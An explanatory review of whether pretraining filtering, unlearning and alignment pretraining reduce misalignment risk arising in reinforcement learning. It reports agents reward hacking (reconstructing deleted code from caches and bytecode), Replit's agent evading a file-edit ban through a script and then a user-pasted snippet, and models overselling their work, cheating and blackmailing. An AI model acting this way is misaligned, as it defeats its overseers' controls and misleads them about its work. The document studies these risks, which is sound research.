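# How much misalignment risk from reinforcement learning is left after data-level interventions

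## Data-level interventions and the claim that they miss most misalignment risk

Large language models first learn to predict text, and later stages of training teach them to answer questions, use tools and finish tasks. Data-level interventions are safety measures that target the text. Developers can remove documents on dangerous subjects before training, try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or add documents in which AI systems behave well. Some AI safety researchers doubt that these measures address the failures they fear most. They think a model learns to cheat, accumulate power or deceive mainly during reinforcement learning, when it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If they are right, a developer could clean the text thoroughly, make the model much less useful to criminals, and still face most of the danger from the model itself.

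### Training a coding agent, stage by stage

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained an agent to read a code repository, edit files and run commands until it has solved a programming task. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a pretrained open model from the company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters.

During pretraining, a model reads a very large corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on whether a program runs, so buggy code counts as much as working code. The model gains knowledge and learns how different writers behave, such as how careful and careless maintainers answer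 bug reports, or how an AI talks in a novel. Its pretraining prior is the range of behaviour it predicts for an AI character from text alone.

Cursor then continued training with the same objective on a corpus made up mostly of code. Its researchers call this stage continued pretraining, but the more general name is midtraining. In their tests on a smaller model, the lower the loss after midtraining and a little fine-tuning, the more reward the model later earned in reinforcement learning. So the text stages affect the results of reinforcement learning, at least in terms of skill.

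Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, still with the loss −log p. Reinforcement learning changes the objective to the expected reward of a whole attempt. Cursor's system draws a coding problem, has the model make several separate attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters to make the actions in the better attempts more probable. The model is called a policy, written π(a | x, h), which gives the probability of each action a for a task x and the history h of the attempt so far. Every token the model wrote in an attempt shares the final reward, whether or not it contributed to the success.

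Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the checked result, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different coding agent, defines a task as a description, a working environment and a verifier. Some of the verifier's tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. The report warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests.

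Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026), on the next version of the same agent, describes the model exploiting flaws of this sort. In the tasks, an agent removes a feature from a codebase, and the model is rewarded for rebuilding it so that the tests pass. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Both are reward hacking, because the model got the reward through a flaw in the setup instead of doing the task. It presumably learned to read bytecode from text, but the incentive to do so here came from the tests.

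Besides rewarding outcomes, Cursor rewards coding style and communication, and it adds more rewards when the model behaves oddly during training, such as by leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Data-level interventions don't change any of these rewards.

### What filtering, unlearning and alignment pretraining change

Filtering removes text before the model sees it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score each document in a corpus for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They dropped every document above a threshold and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) flagged individual tokens instead, and either withheld the training signal on those tokens or replaced them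 with a blank marker. Both methods leave the model without certain knowledge, but *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, points out that someone can still supply that knowledge in post-training or in the prompt.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One family of methods raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, reversing what pretraining did. Another locates the knowledge inside the network and disrupts it. But the knowledge tends to come back, and according to Rathi and Radford, current methods fail after an adversary fine-tunes the model for a few steps.

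Alignment pretraining adds text to change the model's expectations more than its knowledge. Much of the interest in it comes from the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, which holds that models pick up bad behaviour from writing about badly behaved AI. The researcher Alex Turner has done the most to develop this hypothesis. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives a more mechanical reason why alignment pretraining could work. A model starts reinforcement learning without information about what the reward is, so training in effect searches through the model's prior until it finds something that earns reward. If documents have already made a good character prominent in the prior, the search may settle on that character. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, cites an experiment in which researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (training on machine-written documents)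 to describe an unpleasant AI character that flatters the model grading it. They then trained for only some of the described traits, and the others appeared as well.

How much work pretraining interventions add depends on whether the model has already been trained. Rathi and Radford say filtering adds little because their classifiers use a small fraction of the computation that pretraining needs, which holds for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. *Position* ranks pretraining interventions as the most effortful kind because they mean training again from scratch, as a developer who finds the problem in a finished model would have to do.

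### Misuse and misalignment

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by attacking a power grid. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Their example is a model that gives an answer it knows is wrong but that passes human checking. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover a learned bias as well as a worked-out plan. They also don't treat the boundary between the two categories as sharp, since a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights.

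The countermeasures in their scheme are placed where the sceptics would expect. They list unlearning under misuse, noting that it has so far been technically elusive. They also list the inability argument there, which is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

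Reducing the risk of misalignment can even increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think other techniques could avoid this trade-off. An AI that faithfully does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible. Progress on one risk is therefore poor evidence about the other.

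Filtering training data limits what a misaligned model can do within the filtered subject. A model that does not know how to make a pathogen cannot make one for a terrorist or for its own purposes. Filtering helps much less with a coding agent that sabotages its developers' work, because the agent needs programming skill and an understanding of how software teams operate, and the developers want it to have both.

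### The argument and its two versions

The case against relying on data-level measures runs as follows.

1. Reward hacking, power-seeking and deception arise mostly from outcome-based reinforcement learning.
2. Data-level interventions act on what a model knows and on what it expects an AI to be like.
3. They therefore mainly reduce misuse risk and leave most misalignment risk where it was.
4. Because they are cheap and produce claims that are easy to state, they can draw effort away from misalignment.

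People hold stronger and weaker versions of the claim that data-level interventions miss most misalignment risk. The strong version is that pretraining content hardly affects whether the finished model is misaligned, because later training overwrites it. The weak version is that changing the text can't reduce an important share of the risk, however well it reduces the rest. Good evidence that some misalignment starts in pretraining and survives post-training would seriously undermine the strong version but not the weak one. A reviewer needs only the weak version to reject a filter as a complete answer.

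### The AI Futures Project's essay

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explicitly defends the first premise in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), a reply to critics who had told the group that stories about AI takeover might help to cause one. The reply divides training into Phase 1, which is pretraining; Phase 2A, in which developers reinforce answers that fit the values they have chosen; and Phase 2B, which is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model on problems with correct answers and reinforce the strategies that reach them. The group considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks both post-training phases matter much more.

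Its evidence for Phase 2A is that Anthropic's Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, rather than like a robot from a film. Claude even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is not a prevailing concern in internet text. For Phase 2B, the group cites a story about Replit, whose agent builds software for users. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told the story in The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 podcast *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*. Replit's prompt told the agent not to edit a certain configuration file, but the agent edited it anyway. When Replit made direct edits return an error, the agent wrote a script to make the edit. Replit then built a proper sandbox, and the agent gave the user a piece of code and suggested pasting it into the file.

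Masad's example vividly illustrates what the group fears, but it is weak evidence about causes. He saw single-minded pursuit of a goal and did not explain which training stage produced it. The model could have learned to get round permission errors from programmers' forums, which are full of people doing so. To blame reinforcement learning with any confidence, one would want to test the same model on the same locked file before and after that stage.

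The group also expects Phase 2B to matter more as its share of compute grows, from between 1 and 10 per cent at the time of writing to 50 per cent by 2026. It concedes that it knows of no formal argument that a share of compute equals a share of the value system, and offers the link as an intuition. The forecast has held up reasonably well, as far as one can tell from a single product. Cursor puts 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute into additional training and reinforcement learning, though that figure includes midtraining. The intuition is shakier, because text prediction gives the model a signal at every token, whereas an attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in one reward, which Cursor itself describes as a noisy guide to what went wrong. The same amount of compute could therefore influence the model's values more or less in reinforcement learning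 than in text prediction.

The essay's experimental evidence is a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu and colleagues. They trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude constantly hacks its rewards, and the model hacked more than a version trained on documents that reported the opposite. Post-training aimed at behaviour sharply reduced the hacking, though the group acknowledges in a footnote that a slight increase remained in one condition. This is decent evidence that later training can override the effects of training on documents, but not that misalignment comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning, a separate claim that the essay tends to conflate with the first. A reader also objects in a comment on the essay that a model may fall back on characters it learned from text when it faces situations far from anything in post-training.

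The essay is confident, but it does not argue for the strong version of the claim. The group accepts that self-fulfilling misalignment can happen under the right conditions, and it recommends cleaning the training data if later experiments show a serious problem.

### Where the premises are weakest

Hubinger puts numbers on the first premise. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10 per cent chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment, 10–15 per cent that reinforcement learning would select a misaligned persona from those already in the model, and 20–25 per cent that outcome-based training on long real-world tasks would create power-seeking agents. By November 2025 he had cut the pretraining figure to 1–5 per cent and still found the long-task scenario the most concerning, though he said developers had barely encountered it yet. These are one researcher's judgements.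 In the second scenario, reinforcement learning selects among personas the model learned from text, and Hubinger attributes blackmail by current models to personas drawn from AI fiction. Better documents might remove some of those personas, so data-level work could address more of the risk than his pretraining figure alone covers.

A more recent statement is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which describes Claude models that oversell their work, skip the hard parts of a task and sometimes cheat. It blames mainly poor reinforcement learning incentives on tasks that are hard to grade. That explanation fits the behavior, since the models tend to skip what a grader would struggle to check. But it is an inference from one person's heavy use, and the author is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the incentives on today's training tasks were perfect.

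The sharpest disagreement is over how strongly reinforcement learning selects for bad traits. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one commenter argues that the prior left by pretraining is largely benign and that reinforcement learning selects too weakly to overcome it. Hubinger answers that if a task can only be done well by acquiring resources and influence, every model that scores well will do so, however benign the prior. Cursor reports a result on a related question, whether reinforcement learning leads a model to new solutions. If training only made the model favour solutions it could already find, its success rate with several tries per problem would stay flat while its average rose. For Composer 2 both rose, which suggests that training reached new solutions. But this result concerns coding skill, and whether motives work the same way is an open question.

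The second premise supports the third less strongly than it seems to. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI might scheme or sabotage, which could make a model both less able and less inclined to do either. They propose this as a research direction and did not test it.

The fourth premise is a prediction about how developers will allocate money and attention, and it has the least support. The procedure that Shah and colleagues describe shows one way it could come true. If tests show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer concludes that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are required. Those mitigations include monitoring and access restrictions, which in a different form are also defences against a misaligned model. If filtering the data pushes a test score below the threshold, the developer might therefore not build safeguards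 that are still needed against misalignment.

A reviewer who has a data-level measure to assess can put these questions to whoever proposes it:

- What can the model no longer do, and does that hold after fine-tuning or when someone supplies the missing information?
- What behaviour will the rewards in later training favour?
- Has reinforcement learning of that kind produced misaligned behaviour in experiments, and how closely did the conditions match?
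- When a model has already misbehaved, what shows whether the cause was text or reward?
- Did anyone measure the benefit of added documents after reinforcement learning, or only before it?
- If the safety case rests on inability, does it cover harm that no user asked for?
- What else could the same staff and compute have done about misalignment?

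## Checking what a filtered or unlearned model can no longer do

A developer who filters dangerous subjects out of the training data usually claims that the model doesn't know how to do certain things. How much to trust that claim depends on how the developer built the filter and tested the model, and on how much work it would take someone else to restore the knowledge.

### Building the filter

The developer first needs a target that a classifier can recognise in text and a test can measure afterwards. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic targeted weapons knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) targeted biology related to bioweapons but harmless enough to study openly. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology, because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring. These stand-ins make the research possible, but none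 of the three teams measured whether the filter would stop someone from making a weapon.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. They compared several classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and raises few false alarms. Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of the forbidden content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the smaller model. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the pretrained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A good F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a filter will remove knowledge from the finished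 model.

To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues screened training documents for key terms before running a classifier. They used a language model to extract the terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and sent only training documents with at least two of those terms to the classifier. More than 90 per cent of the training documents needed no further check, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training did.

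A stricter threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and chose one that reduced weapons knowledge without a significant drop elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strongest filter used no classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets a strict threshold and has enough compute to make up for the lost text.

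The developer then pretrains two models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the full corpus. Both need to train on the same amount of text, or the filtered model might do worse because it had less training. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool to keep the sizes equal, while O'Brien and colleagues repeated some documents until both models had trained on 550 billion tokens. Without such a pair, it is hard to know what effect a filter had. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the frontier developers who mentioned filtering at the time did not say precisely what they removed or how they evaluated the result.

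Finally, the developer tests for the knowledge the model should lack and the knowledge it should still have. Most of these studies use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46 per cent on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

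Tests for collateral damage have a similar weakness, because they often cover subjects far from the one the developer removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) extends WMDP with expert-level but safe questions close to the dangerous ones. A model can lose much of this neighbouring knowledge while its overall score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, stays high. The benchmark is meant for unlearning, but filtering could cause the same loss.

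### What the models lost

In the Anthropic study, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25 per cent that guessing would earn:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. This is fair evidence that a filter can be selective, but the effect is less than three percentage points on a model that already knew little about the subject. The team describes the model's size only as "medium" and leaves testing its resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

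O'Brien and colleagues got a clearer result with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering seems to work better as models grow, at least over the sizes that researchers have tried. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, filtering individual tokens had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 7,000, while filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion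 parameters. As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on the rest. The team also trained a single model with a detachable module for each sensitive subject, so that a developer can switch off virology for most users and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering.

The average effect of filtering can overstate the protection against a particular threat. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids in roughly the way that language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the average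 correlation between prediction and experiment fell by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed on others. But most of that drop came from retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the average greatly overstates the protection against flu.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it, so the developer also needs to know how much training would restore the abilities that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text like what they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards, which attackers can typically defeat within several hundred steps.

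That is a big improvement over a very low standard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would now cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, noting that WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make even though they cover fairly harmless material. Suitable data is much easier to get for protein models, because databases of viral sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model with $47 to $79 of computing.

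Results also depend heavily on what researchers count as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, which makes filtering look far more fragile than in *Deep Ignorance*. Some of the difference probably comes from the measure. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* test particular facts. The *DETER* models were also much smaller. Developers who report that filtering withstood fine-tuning should specify which kind of test they used.

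Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only a few hundred papers' worth of text.

### Why unlearning is easier to undo

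One widely used unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles random noise, while its activity on other subjects stays the same. The model can meet this objective without losing the knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this makes unlearning fragile, because the model learns suppressors that hold the knowledge back, and retraining bypasses them.

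The strongest evidence for this explanation is an experiment cited in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the model must have kept that knowledge through unlearning. An attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing facts and train the model on them.

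Glarou and Jaggi's results for their largest models show how misleading a test can be if the developer runs it only before tampering. The middle column gives the increase in loss on medical questions over an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model seems to know less. In this experiment, they applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

| Method | Increase in medical loss before fine-tuning | Tokens needed for recovery |
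|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model appears to have the least knowledge of the four. But it recovered that knowledge with fewer tokens than the token-filtered model, and with about a fourteenth of the tokens the suppressed model needed. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern. Their RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models, but the loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

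Unlearning can also wear off without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the biology test didn't change, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A developer who applies such a method and then continues training for another purpose could accidentally undo the safeguard, so they should repeat the tests on the final model.

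### Facts and general skills

Filtering is well suited to preventing misuse because much of what a would-be weapon maker lacks is specific information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on such knowledge because the facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. They suspect that it works less well on propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. They suggest this partly to explain earlier results in which models trained on less toxic text sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the similarly limited claim that filtering is effective against some undesired capabilities.

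The abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous are mostly general. Planning, persuasion and finding loopholes help with ordinary work, and a model can learn them from almost any kind of text. Bug reports, legal commentary and board game guides, for example, all show people looking for gaps in rules. A classifier strict enough to remove all the text that teaches these abilities would also remove much of what makes the model competent.

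None of these teams tried to filter out a general skill, so this is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the damage to neighbouring subjects supports it. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, their largest model's loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and only 0.03 on general subjects. Biology suffered because it overlaps with medicine. Planning overlaps with nearly everything a developer wants the model to do, so there may be no subjects distant enough to avoid the damage. Withholding some knowledge could still limit what a misaligned model can do.

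Even when a fact has been cleanly removed from a model, the model can use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

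O'Brien and colleagues argue that a filtered model with a search tool adds little, because a person who can give it the tool could also use the tool directly. This argument is weaker for today's agents, which can run many searches and combine the results for someone who wouldn't know where to start. A misaligned agent with web access could also look things up for its own purposes. A company that keeps its model's weights private can benefit from the model's ability to use retrieved information, by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. Developers should test a filtered model with the tools it will have in deployment.

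### Filters for misaligned behaviour

A developer can also filter out examples of bad behaviour to try to make the model less inclined to misbehave. Two studies from 2026 tried this during post-training.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a dataset and predicts whether fine-tuning on it will make a model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. They used the predictions to clean the data. In each round, the system forecasts the risk of each failure, and a classifier given the forecast removes the examples that seem responsible. The process stops when no forecast is higher than it would be for harmless data.

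They tested the method on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of chats for training assistants. The conversations had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They fine-tuned four models on the cleaned data and gave them multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. Fine-tuning on data cleaned by the forecast-based filter added the least misalignment in all four models, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. The results were mixed when they compared the filter with deleting the same number of conversations at random, so some of its apparent benefit may come from the amount of data removed rather than the choice of examples.

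Multiple-choice answers also poorly predict what a model does in a long conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues ran an automated audit of GPT-4.1's behaviour after fine-tuning and found that misalignment rose by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter and 0.13 with no filter. The error bars overlap, so the audit does not establish a benefit from the filter. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, and they list reinforcement learning among the settings they have yet to test.

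The other study gives a reason to doubt that removing bad samples is enough. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides it towards the teacher's own preferences. For each token x that the student writes, the loss includes the term

log π_student(x) − log π_teacher(x)

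where π is the probability that each model gives to that token. Lowering the loss makes the student favour the tokens that the teacher finds likely. The researchers had first made the teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. The student started out well behaved, and the prompts used for distillation were harmless.

In one version of the experiment, another model checked the student's answers before each update and removed the 15 to 20 per cent that looked misaligned or incoherent. After training, the Llama student gave misaligned answers 39.6 per cent of the time with the filter and 39.3 per cent without it. The rates were 37.6 and 36.8 per cent for Qwen, and 33.8 and 34.4 per cent for OLMo. The student learned the teacher's misalignment from the probabilities attached to answers that looked fine.

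Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, distilling a well-behaved teacher into a misaligned Llama student using the same harmful answers that had made the student misaligned. The student's rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3 to 3.3 per cent. So in distillation, the training signal can almost completely outweigh the content of the text. The choice of data still affected how much misalignment passed from a misaligned teacher to the student. The Llama student gave misaligned answers 67.2 per cent of the time after training on general requests and 24.5 per cent after training on maths problems, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model.

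These results are suggestive for reinforcement learning, but they come from distillation, where a misaligned teacher supplies a signal at every token. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has no such teacher. If a developer caught and discarded every reward hack, the model would get no reward for hacking, so a filter might work better than it did in distillation. It would still miss any hacks that the checker didn't recognise.

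Askin and colleagues have some evidence that filtering misaligned examples out of pretraining could help. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. They then fine-tuned the model to give the misaligned answer in one narrow setting and measured how often it did so elsewhere. On the hardest task, the rate was about 7 per cent when 32.5 per cent of the pretraining examples were misaligned, and about 15 per cent when all of them were. On the easiest task, the pretraining mix made little difference. Because the "misaligned" answers in this language are harmless, the experiment is only weak evidence about what would happen with real text.

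### How filtering could backfire

If a developer removes every discussion of reward hacking from the pretraining data, the model will probably try fewer hacks when reinforcement learning begins. But if the tasks have flaws, it will eventually stumble on a hack and be rewarded for it. The filter will also have removed much of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad, and why. Some researchers worry that without this information, the model might draw a worse lesson from the reward than its developers would, and might be less able to recognise the hack as a mistake and correct itself.

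None of the filtering studies here tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained with medical tokens removed still learned to recognise these questions. They refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

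Rathi and Radford think the successful models had simply learned to tell familiar from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at distinctions within the missing subject, such as separating neurology from infectious disease. If the same holds for reward hacking, a filtered model might detect something strange about a task and still be unable to tell a hack from a clever but legitimate fix, which is the distinction it would need to make during reinforcement learning.

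Cameron Tice and colleagues, who have tested both removing text about AI and adding more of it, have replied that they don't expect to recommend removing it. Their main concern is that a model trained without discussion of AI would reason much worse about the subject, making it less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers. They found that adding documents about well-behaved AI was much more effective than filtering. They think a developer could in principle leave all the information about AI in the training data and teach the model to identify with a character unrelated to the badly behaved AIs it has read about.

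## Working out what reinforcement learning will reward

Filtering data and adding documents change how a model behaves at the start of reinforcement learning. How much of that change lasts depends on which behaviour the rewards favour and how quickly training strengthens it. A developer can work out much of this before training anything.

### The update rule

Suppose a model attempts a task x, taking action aₜ after history hₜ, and the whole attempt earns a reward R. Training moves the model's parameters along the policy gradient, which is the average over many attempts of

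(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x, hₜ)

The baseline b is usually the average reward for attempts at the same task, so R − b, called the advantage, measures how much better than usual this attempt did. The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make an action more likely. Training therefore makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt beat the average, and less likely if it fell below.

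Honesty and effort are not terms in this formula, so they affect the update only if they affect R. If one attempt fixes a bug, another overwrites the test that detects it, and both score 1, training gives them the same weight.

The formula also leaves out what a model would do on tasks outside the training set. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to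 zero, although no reward had discouraged answering B. The researchers set up this failure deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical flawed task, a hack always earns a reward of 1.0, and honest work earns 0.6 on average because the model sometimes fails. If the model hacks with probability p, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p.

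To keep the mathematics simple, treat hacking and honest work as two single actions, each with its own adjustable score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the plain gradient then moves each action's logit at the rate

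π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where r(a) is the action's reward. Because of the factor π(a), a rare action's logit moves slowly however well the action scores. In the example, the log-odds of hacking, ln(p / (1 − p)), grow by 0.8 × p(1 − p) per unit of training. When p is 1 per cent, that is only about 0.008.

The natural policy gradient removes this handicap. It measures the size of a step by how far the model's probabilities move, instead of how far its parameters move, and in this example that cancels the factor π(a). The log-odds of hacking then grow by a constant 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 per unit, and p follows

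dp/dt = 0.4 × p(1 − p)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural gradient converges on the best-scoring policy in simple settings like this one. When the task has a flaw, the best-scoring policy is the one that exploits it.

A hacking rate of 50 per cent corresponds to log-odds of zero, and a starting rate of 1 per cent to −4.6, so the natural gradient takes 4.6 / 0.4 = 11.5 units of time. For the plain gradient, adding up the changing rate gives a time of roughly 1.25 / p when the starting hacking rate p is small.

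| Starting rate of hacking | Units to reach 50%, natural gradient | Units to reach 50%, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 1,270 |
| 0.01% | 23 | 12,500 |

The size of a unit depends on the learning rate, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. Suppose a filter cuts the starting rate of hacking from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Under the natural gradient, hacking then takes twice as long to reach 50 per cent. Under the plain gradient it takes about 93 times as long, and after 1,000 units the rate is still only about 0.011 per cent. If the run ended there, the filter would have worked as well as eliminating hacking entirely.

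In both cases, reinforcement learning eventually favours the hack with or without the filter, because the hack scores 0.4 more than honest work at every value of p.

### Which column real training resembles

Many developers use a method called GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for attempts at the same task. On a problem too hard to solve honestly, this division greatly increases the advantage of a rare hack. If 15 of 16 attempts score 0 and one hack scores 1, the hack's advantage is 0.94 before the division and about 3.9 after it. When around half the honest attempts succeed, the rewards already vary a lot and the division makes much less difference.

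Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports measurements that can be compared with the two formulas. The company, which offers tools for training models, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It recorded how often each word appeared before training and how many training steps passed before half the stories contained it. The last two columns below show each formula's predictions, scaled to match the result for "forgotten" and assuming that every word carried the same reward advantage.

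| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50%, measured | Natural gradient would give | Plain gradient would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 431 |

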